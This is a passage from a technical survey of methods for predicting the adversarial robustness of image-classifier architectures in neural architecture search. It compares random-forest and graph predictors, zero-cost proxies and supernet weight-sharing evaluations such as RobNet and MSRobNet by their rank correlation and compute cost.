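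| Forest, GRAF | 0.32 (66%) | 0.52 (76%) | 0.67 (83.5%) |
| Forest, zero-cost proxies | 0.34 (67%) | 0.47 (73.5%) | 0.59 (79.5%) |
| Forest, all three inputs | 0.35 (67.5%) | 0.56 (78%) | 0.70 (85%) |

With GRAF, the list of hand-computed graph features, the forest ranks networks much better than the graph network BRP-NAS at 128 labels, but the two are practically level at 1,024. A gap of 0.15 in tau is substantial and matters most when fewer than a thousand labels are available, although Kadlecová and colleagues describe BRP-NAS as slightly worse than the forests on the robustness tasks.

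The choice of features matters as much as the choice of model. A forest with one-hot inputs needs 1,024 labels to reach 0.51, while one with GRAF inputs reaches 0.52 with 128. GRAF includes the path lengths, whereas with one-hot encoding the forest has to learn from the labels which operations lie on the same path.

BRP-NAS needs more labels even though it also takes the graph as input. This is surely due in part to its size, since it has about 1.08 million weights to fit. The results with GRAF features appended to the embedding suggest that size is not the only reason. With 128 labels, adding these features raised tau from 0.58 to 0.69 for clean accuracy, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 for PGD at 1/255, where a forest with the same features reached 0.52.

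The graph network had the same features as the forest, so missing information can't explain that result. The linear final layer is a more likely cause, because it can't combine features the way a tree can. A tree can, for example, check the longest convolution path only in cells with exactly two convolutions. If robustness depends on such combinations more than clean accuracy does, this limitation would hurt predictions more on the PGD labels than on the clean ones. With 1,024 labels and PGD at 0.5/255, adding GRAF lowered the graph network's tau from 0.61 to 0.55, which looks like overfitting.

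Zero-cost proxies help most when labels are scarce. With 32 labels, the proxy forest ranks networks slightly better than the GRAF forest, but with 1,024 its tau is 0.08 lower. Adding proxies to GRAF with 1,024 labels raises tau from 0.67 to 0.70, which means 85% of pairs are ranked correctly instead of 83.5%. Computing the proxies requires building every candidate network and running a batch of images through it, so leaving them out is a reasonable choice.

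### Why PGD at 0.5/255 is often harder than at 1/255

One would expect prediction to get steadily harder as the attack gets stronger. Instead, the middle budget usually gives the lowest scores, as these results for forests with 1,024 PGD labels show:

| Input | 0.1/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| GRAF | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Zero-cost proxies | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
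| All three | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

BRP-NAS shows the same dip for both attacks. The likely reason, though nobody seems to have tested it, is that many pairs of networks change places somewhere between the smallest and the largest budget. Suppose network A has a clean accuracy of 94% and network B 90%, and PGD reduces them as follows:

| Budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 90% | 87% |
| 0.5/255 | 60% | 60% |
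| 1/255 | 30% | 40% |

Network A ranks higher at 0.1/255 because its clean accuracy is better, and network B ranks higher at 1/255 because it is more robust. In between, their accuracies are so close that a small error in the label or the prediction reverses their order. The order of good networks does change with attack strength, since a search for the highest clean accuracy finds networks that are far from the best under PGD at 1/255.

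The dip disappears with only 32 labels. BRP-NAS scores 0.24 at 0.5/255 and 0.21 at 1/255, and the GRAF forest scores 0.32 at both. A predictor trained on so few examples may learn little beyond what makes a network accurate in general, and that knowledge is more useful at the smaller budget. This explanation could be tested by using the published accuracies to count the pairs of networks that change order between budgets.

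### Predicting clean and robust accuracy together

Forests that predict clean and PGD accuracy together have higher tau values than forests that predict PGD accuracy alone, but the joint scores only match the average of the two separate scores. That average is higher than the PGD score because clean accuracy is easier to predict. The difference therefore doesn't show that the joint task is easier, although Kadlecová and colleagues concluded that it seems to be. The table below uses the PGD score at 0.1/255 in place of the clean score because BRP-NAS scores almost the same on both.

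| Input | Labels | PGD 1/255 alone | PGD 0.1/255 alone | Average | Joint forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 128 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| One-hot | 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.625 | 0.63 |
| GRAF | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.745 | 0.74 |
| All three | 32 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| All three | 128 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.665 | 0.66 |
| All three | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.765 | 0.77 |

Lukasik and colleagues reported the same apparent benefit, using a different score. Their measure is

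$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean label. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the mean every time. On CIFAR-10 their forest had an $R^2$ of 0.97 for clean accuracy and 0.65 for PGD at 1/255, which average to 0.81. The joint forest scored exactly 0.81. They tested four attacks on three image datasets, and in all twelve cases the joint score is within 0.01 of the average. The scikit-learn library averages $R^2$ over the targets by default, which would produce this pattern.

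A joint forest could still help with one target and hurt the other by the same amount. Comparing the joint and separate forests on the robust labels alone would test this. Until someone reports that comparison, the only demonstrated reason to predict both targets at once is that it saves a second round of training.

### Baselines a predictor has to beat

A tau of 0.68 is only impressive if simpler methods do worse, and the most important one to compare is ranking networks by clean accuracy. If clean and adversarial accuracy are jointly normal, Wu and colleagues' Spearman coefficients imply that a perfect ranking by clean accuracy would have a tau of about 0.71 on FGSM labels at 8/255 after ordinary training, and about 0.22 on PGD labels at the same perturbation size. FGSM results therefore need this baseline more than PGD results do.

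Measuring clean accuracy requires training every network, so the fairest comparison is with a predictor trained on clean labels. For PGD at 1/255, scoring that predictor's ranking against the robust labels would show how much of the 0.68 ranking score comes from learning about robustness.

Parameter count and FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations in one pass through the network) need no labels at all. Ha, Kim and Hwang (2023), in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*, tested both against several zero-cost proxies, including their own, CRoZe. They measured Spearman's coefficient on CIFAR-10 for normally trained NAS-Bench-201 networks:

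| Score | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| Parameter count | 0.747 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| nwot | 0.687 | 0.513 | 0.522 |
| GradNorm | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| SynFlow | 0.777 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| CRoZe | 0.823 | 0.801 | 0.826 |

GradNorm adds up the sizes of the weight gradients, and SynFlow is computed from the untrained weights without any images. CRoZe compares two versions of an untrained network. The first receives clean images, while the second has its weights shifted in the direction that raises the loss and receives images altered by FGSM. At each layer, CRoZe measures how similar the two versions are in their internal features, their gradients and their weights after one training step, then multiplies the three similarities. The score is the sum of these products over all layers.

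These coefficients are fairly hard to beat. With the same normal approximation, 0.747 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.55, and 0.823 to about 0.63. Counting parameters would then rank networks by clean accuracy better than BRP-NAS does with 32 labels (0.48), and CRoZe would beat BRP-NAS even at 128 labels (0.58). The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used somewhat different sets of networks, but with only a few dozen labels, it is certainly worth checking whether the predictor beats a parameter count.

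But parameter count can't rank networks of the same size. Only two of the five operations in NAS-Bench-201 have weights, so there are at most 28 different counts, one for each combination of 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions on six edges. The 408 equal-sized networks that Jung and colleagues compared all get the same score, although their robustness varies widely. A structure-only predictor can separate them, so it would be useful to report its tau within such a group as well as its overall score.

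Adding parameter count and FLOPs to GRAF doesn't help, presumably because GRAF already counts the operations. With 1,024 labels and PGD at 1/255, tau is 0.67 without the two features and 0.66 with them. Adding them to one-hot inputs with 32 labels raises tau from 0.19 to 0.28.

### Jacobians, Hessians and zero-cost proxies

Some baselines measure sensitivity to the input directly. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation δ,

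$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta,$$

so a network with a large Jacobian changes its outputs more. The usual score is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Hessian contains second derivatives of the loss and describes its curvature. If its largest eigenvalue is large, the loss can rise steeply a short distance away even where it is flat at the starting point.

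Lukasik and colleagues' forest takes these two measures and 13 standard proxies, including parameter count and FLOPs, as inputs. The table gives the forest's $R^2$ on CIFAR-10, with every attack at 1/255, when it used all 15 inputs and when it used only the most important one.

| Target | All 15 features | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 (jacov) |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 (snip) |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 (jacov) |
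| APGD | 0.66 | 0.00 (jacov) |
| Square | 0.75 | 0.16 (snip) |

The jacov proxy measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images, and snip estimates how much the loss would change if weights were removed. One such score is nearly enough to predict clean accuracy. For PGD accuracy, a single score does worse than predicting the same average for every network, and the forest needs many features together. No single feature is essential, since removing the most important one lowers the joint score for clean and PGD accuracy only from 0.81 to 0.79.

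Accuracy under stronger attacks isn't harder to predict on every dataset. On the small ImageNet images, $R^2$ rises from 0.65 for FGSM to 0.84 for PGD and 0.87 for APGD. These values can't be compared directly with tau, because a few very poor networks can account for much of the variation that $R^2$ measures but for few of the network pairs used to compute tau.

Individual proxies vary widely in quality. In *ZAPS*, the Spearman coefficients of 13 proxies with clean CIFAR-10 accuracy range from −0.27 to 0.78. Even a high overall coefficient may mostly reflect the number of convolutions in each network. When Kadlecová and colleagues grouped networks by number of convolutions, jacov's correlation with clean accuracy was 0.8 among networks with one convolution and 0 among those with five.

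### Adversarially trained networks and stronger attacks

The main test covers attack budgets only up to 1/255 and uses only networks with ordinary training. A limited search found no published tau for a graph encoder at larger budgets or on adversarially trained networks. There are results for zero-cost proxies, which provide a baseline for structure-only predictors.

Ha and colleagues adversarially trained 500 random NAS-Bench-201 networks and attacked them in seven ways. These are some of the Spearman coefficients:

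| Score | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 0.670 | 0.330 | 0.418 | 0.365 |
| Parameter count | 0.678 | 0.341 | 0.429 | 0.375 |
| nwot | 0.600 | 0.332 | 0.381 | 0.280 |
| GradNorm | 0.659 | 0.336 | 0.400 | 0.405 |
| SynFlow | 0.635 | 0.355 | 0.420 | 0.383 |
| CRoZe | 0.723 | 0.417 | 0.501 | 0.458 |

CRoZe is the best of these, but its coefficient of 0.501 for PGD corresponds to a tau of only about 0.35. None of the older proxies beats parameter count on PGD.

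Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, designed a proxy that doesn't need adversarial examples. In simplified form, it is

$$R=-\exp(\kappa t)\,\left\|\frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)}{h}\right\|.$$

In the first factor, κ measures how similar the weight gradients are for different images, and $t$ is a constant that balances the two factors. The second factor measures how quickly the loss gradient changes along the attack direction $z$, over a distance set by $h$. It estimates the largest Hessian eigenvalue with little computation. A higher $R$ predicts a more robust network.

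On 223 adversarially trained networks from the DARTS search space, the proxy's tau was 0.33, so it ordered about two thirds of the pairs correctly. The best of seven older proxies reached 0.23. With so few networks, the tau between unrelated rankings varies by about 0.045 by chance, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive. Tau also depended on $t$, ranging from 0.26 to 0.34 across the five settings tested.

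On normally trained NAS-Bench-201 networks, the same proxy had a tau of 0.38 for all four attacks at a budget of 0.1/255. At larger budgets, the correlation grew for FGSM, weakened for PGD and vanished for APGD and Square. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the near-zero accuracy of normally trained networks under strong attacks, and recommend testing on adversarially trained networks instead.

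A predictor with a higher tau doesn't necessarily choose a better network. Feng and colleagues ran their search twice and adversarially trained the networks it chose, which averaged 51.98% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Networks chosen by nwot averaged 51.53%, with a standard deviation of 0.89 points, so the difference could be chance. In Wu and colleagues' collection, the network chosen by nwot has 47.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Random search matched that after measuring 150 networks, and local search reached 48.1% with the same number. A structure-only predictor would be clearly worthwhile here only if it found a network with accuracy above 47.1% using far fewer than 150 measurements.

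A predictor trained only on clean accuracy might rank adversarially trained networks rather well. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, clean accuracy after ordinary training has a Spearman coefficient of 0.970 with PGD accuracy at 8/255 after adversarial training. BRP-NAS, trained on the clean accuracies of 1,024 networks, predicts clean accuracy with a Kendall tau of 0.80, or a Spearman coefficient of about 0.95. If its errors are unrelated to the differences between the two rankings, its Spearman coefficient with PGD accuracy after adversarial training would be about 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.92, which is a tau of roughly 0.75. In the worst case, tau would be about 0.65.

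The results of Ha and colleagues complicate this estimate. Their parameter counts correlate at 0.678 with clean accuracy but only at 0.341 with FGSM accuracy. Three rankings can't have arbitrary correlations with one another, and these two values limit the coefficient between clean and FGSM accuracy to

$$0.678\times0.341+\sqrt{(1-0.678^2)(1-0.341^2)}\approx 0.92.$$

Wu and colleagues found 0.989. Both teams used the same attack in training, so the difference probably comes from another factor, such as the length of training or noise between runs. Wu and colleagues' figure deserves more weight because it covers the whole search space with three runs per network. Still, clean accuracy may be a less reliable guide under other training recipes.

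A direct test would settle the matter, and it would need no new labels because Wu and colleagues have published theirs. Fifty runs of BRP-NAS with 1,024 labels would take 2.5 to 5.5 hours on one graphics card.

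## Comparison with weight-sharing evaluation

Weight-sharing evaluation gives each candidate architecture weights from one supernet and measures its accuracy under attack, so it needs no labels from separately trained networks. Wu and colleagues noted in 2024 that most recent searches for robust architectures used weight sharing, so it is the main alternative to a structure-only predictor.

### How a supernet estimates robust accuracy

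The shared weights come from adversarial training with one change. For each batch of images, the procedure draws a random architecture $a$ from the search space, then attacks and updates only the part of the supernet that belongs to $a$. If $W$ stands for all the shared weights and $W_a$ for the part that $a$ uses, the training problem is

$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(W_a,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

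With weight sharing, all architectures that include a convolution on a particular edge use the same weights for it. *When NAS Meets Robustness*, which introduced the RobNet family of classifiers, trains its supernet this way. It generates adversarial images by running seven steps of PGD against the sampled architecture rather than one fixed network.

To extract a candidate after training, we switch off every operation that it lacks. The remaining network can classify images immediately, but usually not well, because its weights are a compromise between many architectures and its batch normalisation statistics are wrong. Batch normalisation rescales the data in each channel using a mean and a variance, which at test time are averages collected during training. In a supernet, those averages mix data from many architectures and do not fit any of them.

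RobNet deals with both problems by adversarially training each extracted network for three more epochs before the PGD attack on validation images. This fine-tuning raises the network's robust accuracy considerably. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses a faster method for its MSRobNet classifiers, which runs ten batches of validation images through the extracted network and recomputes the averages without changing the weights. Without this recalibration, the scores of 200 random architectures were meaningless.

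Fine-tuning takes much longer. The MSRobNet team estimates that one epoch of adversarial training takes about eight times as long as a PGD test on the validation images, so three epochs and a test take about as long as 25 tests.

The team didn't establish which method gives the better ranking. They judged recalibration against a longer, 15-batch recalibration, because three epochs of fine-tuning had failed to bring the networks to similar accuracy. Their result shows that a few batches are enough for a stable ranking, but that ranking could still differ from the ranking of separately trained networks.

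### What RobNet learned from 1,000 architectures

RobNet's cell has 14 edges, each of which can carry a 3×3 separable convolution (which needs less computation than a standard one), a skip connection, both or neither. These 28 yes-or-no choices allow about 270 million cells. The team sampled 1,000 of them from the supernet and fine-tuned each one. The sampled cells averaged 50.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but many scored far lower.

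The team then labelled the best 300 architectures as robust and the worst 300 as not robust, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the label from the 28 choices. This is a simple structure-only predictor trained on supernet scores. It classified 98.7% of the 600 architectures correctly, but the team had fitted it to those same 600. The test also left out the middle 400, which are the hardest to separate.

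Nearly all of the classifier's weights were positive, so adding almost any operation made an architecture more likely to be in the robust group. The team concluded that densely connected networks are more robust. But each added convolution also makes the network larger, and size alone generally improves robustness under adversarial training. A separate comparison gives some evidence that density itself helps. DenseNet-121, a densely connected network with 7 million parameters, reached 47.9% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, while a WideResNet with 36 million parameters reached 47.1%.

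The team built networks from these findings and trained them from scratch. RobNet-small, -medium and -large reached 48.3%, 49.1% and 49.4% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 45.6% for ResNet-18. However, three good networks are weak evidence about the ranking of 1,000, and the team chose them to represent the patterns it had found, not because they had the highest scores.

### Why larger designs get higher scores

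Designers often search with narrow networks and then widen the chosen one to the target size. This is a problem for a supernet because its candidates differ in size. In the MSRobNet supernet with 44 initial channels, the candidates range from 304 million to 1,344 million FLOPs. Larger candidates tend to score higher, but they may lose that advantage when all designs have the same FLOPs.

The table shows two designs that the MSRobNet team found. Design A was the best from a search in the 24-channel supernet, and design B, which the team calls MSRobNet-2000-P, was the best from a search aimed at 2,000 million FLOPs. The score is the average of clean and robust accuracy on the validation images.

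| Initial channels | A: score | A: FLOPs (millions) | B: score | B: FLOPs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.594 | 329 | 0.572 | 261 |
| 44 | 0.623 | 1,037 | 0.620 | 826 |
| 54 | 0.630 | 1,539 | 0.646 | 1,228 |
| 64 | 0.636 | 2,140 | 0.648 | 1,708 |

Design A leads by 2.2 points in the narrowest of these supernets and trails by 1.2 points in the widest, although it still uses more computation there.

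MSRobNet corrects for size with eight supernets, which start with 12, 24, 30, 36, 40, 44, 54 and 64 channels. Each candidate gets a score and a FLOPs count in all eight. The method fits a curve to these points and reads off the score at the target size. The team tried seven kinds of curve that level off as networks grow, and chose

$$f(C)=\frac{a}{1+(C/e^{b})^{c}},$$

where $C$ is the FLOPs count and each candidate has its own fitted $a$, $b$ and $c$. With a negative $c$, the curve rises towards $a$. For example, $a=0.70$, $e^b=20$ million and $c=-0.6$ give 0.577 at 261 million FLOPs, 0.632 at 826 million and 0.655 at 1,708 million, which is close to design B's scores. At 2,000 million the same curve gives 0.658. The team's own fit gives 0.660 for design B and 0.634 for design A.

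To choose the kind of curve, the team left out one supernet at a time, fitted a curve to each architecture's scores in the other seven, and predicted its score in the one left out. Across 200 random architectures, the predicted and actual scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.921. This average omits the 12-channel supernet, which none of the curves predicted well. For each of the others, the fitted curves predicted the ranking better than the scores from any single supernet did.

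The size problem comes from widening the network after the search, so it doesn't arise in every search space. In NAS-Bench-201 all networks have the same channel counts, and nobody rescales them afterwards. If a cell with more convolutions scores higher there, the higher score may be correct. A structure-only predictor would have the same problem as a single supernet if its labels came from narrow networks and the designer then widened the winner. Training every labelled network at the target size would avoid this.

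### FGSM scores and FGSM training

Attacking every candidate with PGD is slow, and MSRobNet requires this in eight supernets. For part of their work, the team replaced PGD with FGSM and used only half of the validation images. This cut the time to score one architecture in all eight supernets from 25 minutes to 3 on a single graphics card.

The substitution works only if the supernet's own training uses PGD. The team scored 200 random architectures with FGSM in two supernets of the same width, and compared each ranking with the one from PGD training and PGD scoring:

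| Attack in supernet training | Attack in scoring | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | FGSM | 0.97 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 0.085 |

Training on FGSM images can give a network misleading gradients instead of real robustness. When this happens, the FGSM scores partly measure how misleading each architecture's gradients are. The team didn't attack the FGSM-trained supernet with PGD, so its weights might still contain some information about the ranking.

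The 0.97 is somewhat inflated because half of each score is the same clean accuracy. This overlap explains only part of the agreement, since FGSM and PGD accuracies without the clean part still had a Kendall's tau above 0.8. The rankings agree less on the best designs. In each of the eight supernets, only three or four of the top five under PGD were also in the top five under FGSM. A search that uses FGSM scores should therefore retest its finalists with PGD.

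### Agreement between supernets and agreement with trained networks

The correlations of 0.921 and 0.97 are both between sets of supernet scores. Neither involves the robust accuracies of networks trained on their own, which matter most when choosing an architecture. All eight MSRobNet supernets share weights in the same way, so if sharing puts certain operations at a disadvantage, it probably does so in all eight. Their scores could then agree closely even if they are wrong.

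*When NAS Meets Robustness* doesn't test this agreement either. It relies on earlier work that found a nearly monotonic relation between supernet accuracy and stand-alone accuracy, but that work measured clean accuracy.

One comparison hints that weight sharing may distort the results. In the 24-channel MSRobNet supernet, clean accuracy and PGD accuracy had a Kendall's tau of only 0.28 across 200 architectures. For separately trained networks on NAS-Bench-201, Wu and colleagues' figures imply a tau of about 0.89. The search spaces differ a great deal, and NAS-Bench-201 contains many very poor cells that rank low on both measures, which could explain much of the gap. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a supernet preserves the relation between clean and robust accuracy.

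A good final network doesn't show that the supernet ranks architectures well. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021), which deals with clean accuracy, describes a supernet whose ranking is purely random. If researchers try several training settings and fully train the network that each one selects, one setting will come out ahead by luck, and they couldn't tell from the final accuracies that the ranking was random. A poor final network is just as ambiguous, because either the supernet or the search algorithm could be at fault. The paper recommends measuring the rank correlation directly.

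Ning and colleagues report that their MSRobNet-2000 beats RobNet-large by 4 to 7 points, but this does not show that their supernets rank well, because the two networks were trained and tested in different set-ups. Under twenty-step PGD, MSRobNet-2000 reaches 53.6% and RobNet-large 49.4%. The RobNet figures match those in the original RobNet paper, where ResNet-18 reached 45.6% under this attack. In the MSRobNet paper, ResNet-18 reaches 51.9%. The change in set-up therefore raises ResNet-18's accuracy by about 6 points, more than the 4.2 points that separate the two searched networks.

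### The two methods on equal terms

A limited search found no study that tests a supernet and a structure-only predictor on the same architectures and robust accuracies. The compute they need is easier to compare. On NAS-Bench-201, Wu and colleagues' adversarial training takes 20 million gradient computations and about 1.84 GPU hours per network. A supernet trained for 400 epochs, as in MSRobNet, would need eight times as many computations, or about 15 GPU hours, if each batch trains one architecture of average size. Attacking one candidate with twenty-step PGD on 10,000 images would add about 66 seconds, or 1% of the time Wu and colleagues need to train one network.

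| | Supernet | Structure-only predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks needed | None | Usually dozens to about a thousand |
| Set-up | About 15 GPU hours | 59 GPU hours for 32 labels, 236 for 128, 1,885 for 1,024 |
| Each new design | About 66 seconds | Almost nothing |
| Bias towards larger designs | Yes, if the designer widens the winner later | Yes, if the labelled networks are smaller than the final one and differ in size |
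| Kendall's tau with separately trained networks, robust accuracy | None found | 0.37 with 128 labels, 0.68 with 1,024 |

The tau values are those of BRP-NAS for PGD at 1/255 on networks with ordinary training, while the costs assume adversarial training.

The supernet takes less compute to set up than the predictor, but more to score each architecture. Scoring all 6,466 distinct architectures with the supernet would take about 134 GPU hours, including its training, which is less than producing 128 labels for the predictor would take. The supernet would use less compute overall than a 128-label predictor for up to about 12,000 architectures, and less than a 32-label predictor for up to about 2,400. Scoring with FGSM would make both limits much higher.

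The gap in set-up computation is also large for bigger networks. An MSRobNet supernet processes 40,000 images in each of 400 epochs, or 16 million in all. Training a final network for 110 epochs on all 50,000 images means processing 5.5 million. One supernet therefore takes about as much computation as three separately trained networks of average size, and all eight take about as much as 23. Getting 200 real labels would take almost nine times as much computation as training the eight supernets.

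Saving compute is useful only if the method still ranks architectures well, and the evidence on ranking is indirect. For clean accuracy, Ning, Tang and colleagues found a tau of 0.512 between supernet losses and stand-alone accuracies in one large search space, while the GATES encoder reached a tau of about 0.74 on NAS-Bench-201 with 78 labels. The predictor's tau is higher, but the two figures come from different search spaces and neither involves attacks, so the difference is only weak evidence in the predictor's favour.

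A direct test would take little computation. It could follow *To Share or Not To Share* (2020), which trains several supernets on CIFAR-10, samples 1,000 architectures at random, and computes Spearman's coefficient between their supernet and stand-alone clean accuracies. Wu and colleagues have already published the robust accuracies that an adversarial version would need. Training one supernet and attacking 1,000 architectures would take about 33 GPU hours, and a predictor could rank the same architectures.

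The test should include more than one way of training the supernet, since the scores may depend on the training method. *To Share or Not To Share* compares four variants. One averages the gradients of three architectures before each update, and another samples architectures in proportion to their number of weights.

### Predictors trained on supernet scores

A predictor and a supernet can also work together. Even at 3 minutes per design, scoring 20,000 designs with the MSRobNet supernets would take about 42 GPU days. The team therefore trained a predictor on the supernet scores and used it to decide which designs to score next:

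1. Score 200 random architectures with the supernets and train the predictor on the results.
2. Run an evolutionary search in which the predictor rates about 2,500 designs, and pick 50 promising ones.
3. Score those 50 with the supernets, add them to the training data and update the predictor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been eight rounds.

The predictor combines a GATES encoder with a three-layer perceptron and is trained with the hinge loss. It rates about 20,000 designs, but the supernets score only 600 of them. At 3 minutes each, those 600 take 30 hours, which agrees with the reported search time of 1.3 GPU days. That time excludes supernet training. A later team put the training time for one such supernet at about two days, so training eight would take roughly 16 days.

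The MSRobNet team also ran an evolutionary search without a predictor. It scored about 400 designs with seven-step PGD, or about 7 GPU days at 25 minutes each. The next table compares the networks from both searches, and from a third that used only one supernet, after full adversarial training. Accuracies are on CIFAR-10, with the attack at 8/255.

| Target FLOPs (millions) | Search | Clean | Twenty-step PGD |
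|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 | Evolution, eight supernets | 85.1% | 53.4% |
| | Predictor, eight supernets | 85.0% | 52.7% |
| | One supernet | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2,000 | Evolution, eight supernets | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| | Predictor, eight supernets | 85.7% | 53.5% |
| | One supernet | 85.3% | 53.0% |

The predictor search did about as well as evolution at 2,000 million FLOPs and 0.7 points worse at 1,560 million. The team trained each of these networks four times, and the PGD accuracies had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points, so even the larger gap could be due to chance. Using eight supernets instead of one also made little difference, improving evolution's results by 0.3 and 0.6 points.

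These results don't isolate the effect of the predictor, because the two searches also used different attacks and search spaces. The evolutionary search could use a different design for each of the network's eight cells, which gives about $3\times10^{67}$ architectures. The initial predictor couldn't make meaningful predictions in that space, so the team gave it a smaller one of about $5\times10^{33}$ architectures, in which cells in the same stage share a design.

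### MORAS-SH and ES-CRNA-ME

MORAS-SH, the system in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, trains a single 44-channel supernet and searches the smaller MSRobNet space for three days. It estimates each candidate's clean and robust error on a fifth of the validation images. A predictor supplies a third objective and is initially trained on 200 candidates scored on all the validation images. Every 20 generations, the search scores ten more candidates on all the images and updates the predictor.

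The team fully trained 16 of the resulting networks. The most robust reached 85.6% clean accuracy and 53.1% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. This is close to the 53.4% that MSRobNet-1560 reached, and it required one supernet instead of eight.

The predictor's contribution is hard to see in these results. The 16 networks averaged about 52.6% under this attack, and four networks from a search without the predictor averaged 52.4%, a gap no larger than the uncertainty in the two averages. The networks found with the predictor were about 0.6 points better in clean accuracy.

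A search that relied on the predictor alone did worse. The team says this is because early predictions were inaccurate and because each update changed the range of predicted values, so a good new design could rank below an old one that an earlier version of the predictor had overrated. Rescoring the whole population after every update would fix the second problem with almost no extra computation. However, the team judged this search by supernet scores, so the result doesn't show how its designs would perform after separate training.

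*Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses scores that take even less computation. Its system, ES-CRNA-ME, searches for networks that resist 11 attacks, including FGSM, PGD, rotations and changes of colour. It first trains a predictor on 200 designs, each scored with the supernet on only 100 images, and then updates the predictor with scores for about 80 designs on 5,000 images each.

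An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points when measured on 100 images, compared with 0.7 points on 5,000 images. Designs tested on the same images share part of that error, but the first 200 scores are still a very rough guide to the ranking.

The team also saved time by merging measures that ranked architectures similarly. They compared the 12 measures (clean accuracy and the 11 attacks) on just five architectures and found seven pairs with a correlation above 0.7. The reported correlations look like Kendall's tau. If they are, the lowest possible value above 0.7 for five architectures is 0.8, and two unrelated rankings reach at least that in 5 of the 120 possible orders. About three of the 66 pairs would therefore exceed 0.7 by chance, so some of the merged attacks may measure different things.

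Together, the two shortcuts cut the search from 2.5 GPU days to 0.5. The final network averaged 71.75% over the 12 measures, compared with 71.51% for the full search, so the shortcuts did not visibly hurt performance. These networks had ordinary training, and the gradient attacks used a budget of 1/255. Sun and colleagues checked the first version of the predictor on 20 designs, again using supernet scores as the ground truth.

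### Errors that the predictor inherits

Let $r(a)$ be the robust accuracy of architecture $a$ after separate training, $s(a)$ its supernet score and $p(a)$ the predictor's estimate. Then

$$p(a)-r(a)=\big[p(a)-s(a)\big]+\big[s(a)-r(a)\big].$$

Testing a predictor against supernet scores measures only the gap between its predictions and those scores. Better training can shrink this gap to zero, but the predictor would then reproduce the supernet's errors exactly.

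Random errors in the supernet's scores matter less than systematic ones. If the supernet happens to score one design too high and a similar one too low, a regression averages out part of the noise, and its estimates may even be better than the scores it learned from. A bias towards larger designs doesn't average out, because the graph shows the number of convolutions and the predictor can learn the bias as if it were a real effect. Training on more supernet scores only makes it learn the bias more precisely.

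Suppose a large design has a supernet score of 50% and a small one 48%, but at equal FLOPs the small one would reach 52% and the large one 51%. A predictor that estimates supernet scores to within half a point would still choose the large design, even though the small one is better at equal FLOPs.

The same limit applies to rankings. If supernet scores had a correlation of 0.6 with stand-alone accuracy, so would a predictor that matched the scores perfectly. Training a small random sample of the designs separately would reveal the problem. These networks could then serve as the labelled set for correcting supernet scores in the way PPNAS corrects proxy scores.

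*ProARD* differs because it never retrains the chosen network. Its supernet contains more than $10^{19}$ versions of a ResNet or MobileNet that differ in depth, width or kernel size, and the expansion of their layers. A user picks a version that suits their device and runs it with the shared weights. The robust accuracy measured in the supernet is therefore that of the network in use, so the second bracket disappears.

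To train the predictor, the ProARD team attacked 2,000 of these subnetworks with twenty-step PGD. The subnetworks needed no extra training, so obtaining the labels took far less computation than it would have with separately trained networks. In a test on 300 other subnetworks, the predictor's typical error in robust accuracy was 0.72 percentage points. The best ResNet version reached 87.0% clean accuracy and 54.2% under PGD, against 84.7% and 52.6% for a ResNet-50 that the team trained separately with a standard method.

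The scores depend heavily on how the supernet was trained. ProARD first trains the largest version, then uses it as a teacher for smaller ones, varying the width first, then also the depth, and finally the expansion. When the team instead sampled versions at random throughout training, the best clean and robust accuracies in the ResNet supernet were 13 and 14 points lower. Both supernets contained the same architectures, so a predictor fitted to one set of scores would be far off on the other. For the same reason, the 0.72-point error doesn't apply to a ProARD design retrained from scratch.

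## Where the predictions fail and how to check them

A structure-only predictor gives an accuracy estimate for every graph it can read, including designs and conditions unlike anything in its training set. Checking whether these estimates are reliable requires training some networks and attacking them. The evidence for several known failures comes from work on clean accuracy, and its relevance to robust accuracy is an inference.

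| Cause of failure | Evidence on robust accuracy | Evidence on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different attack | Measured | – |
| Different training method | Measured | – |
| Different image dataset | Measured | Measured |
| Much larger search space | Reported, with supernet scores | – |
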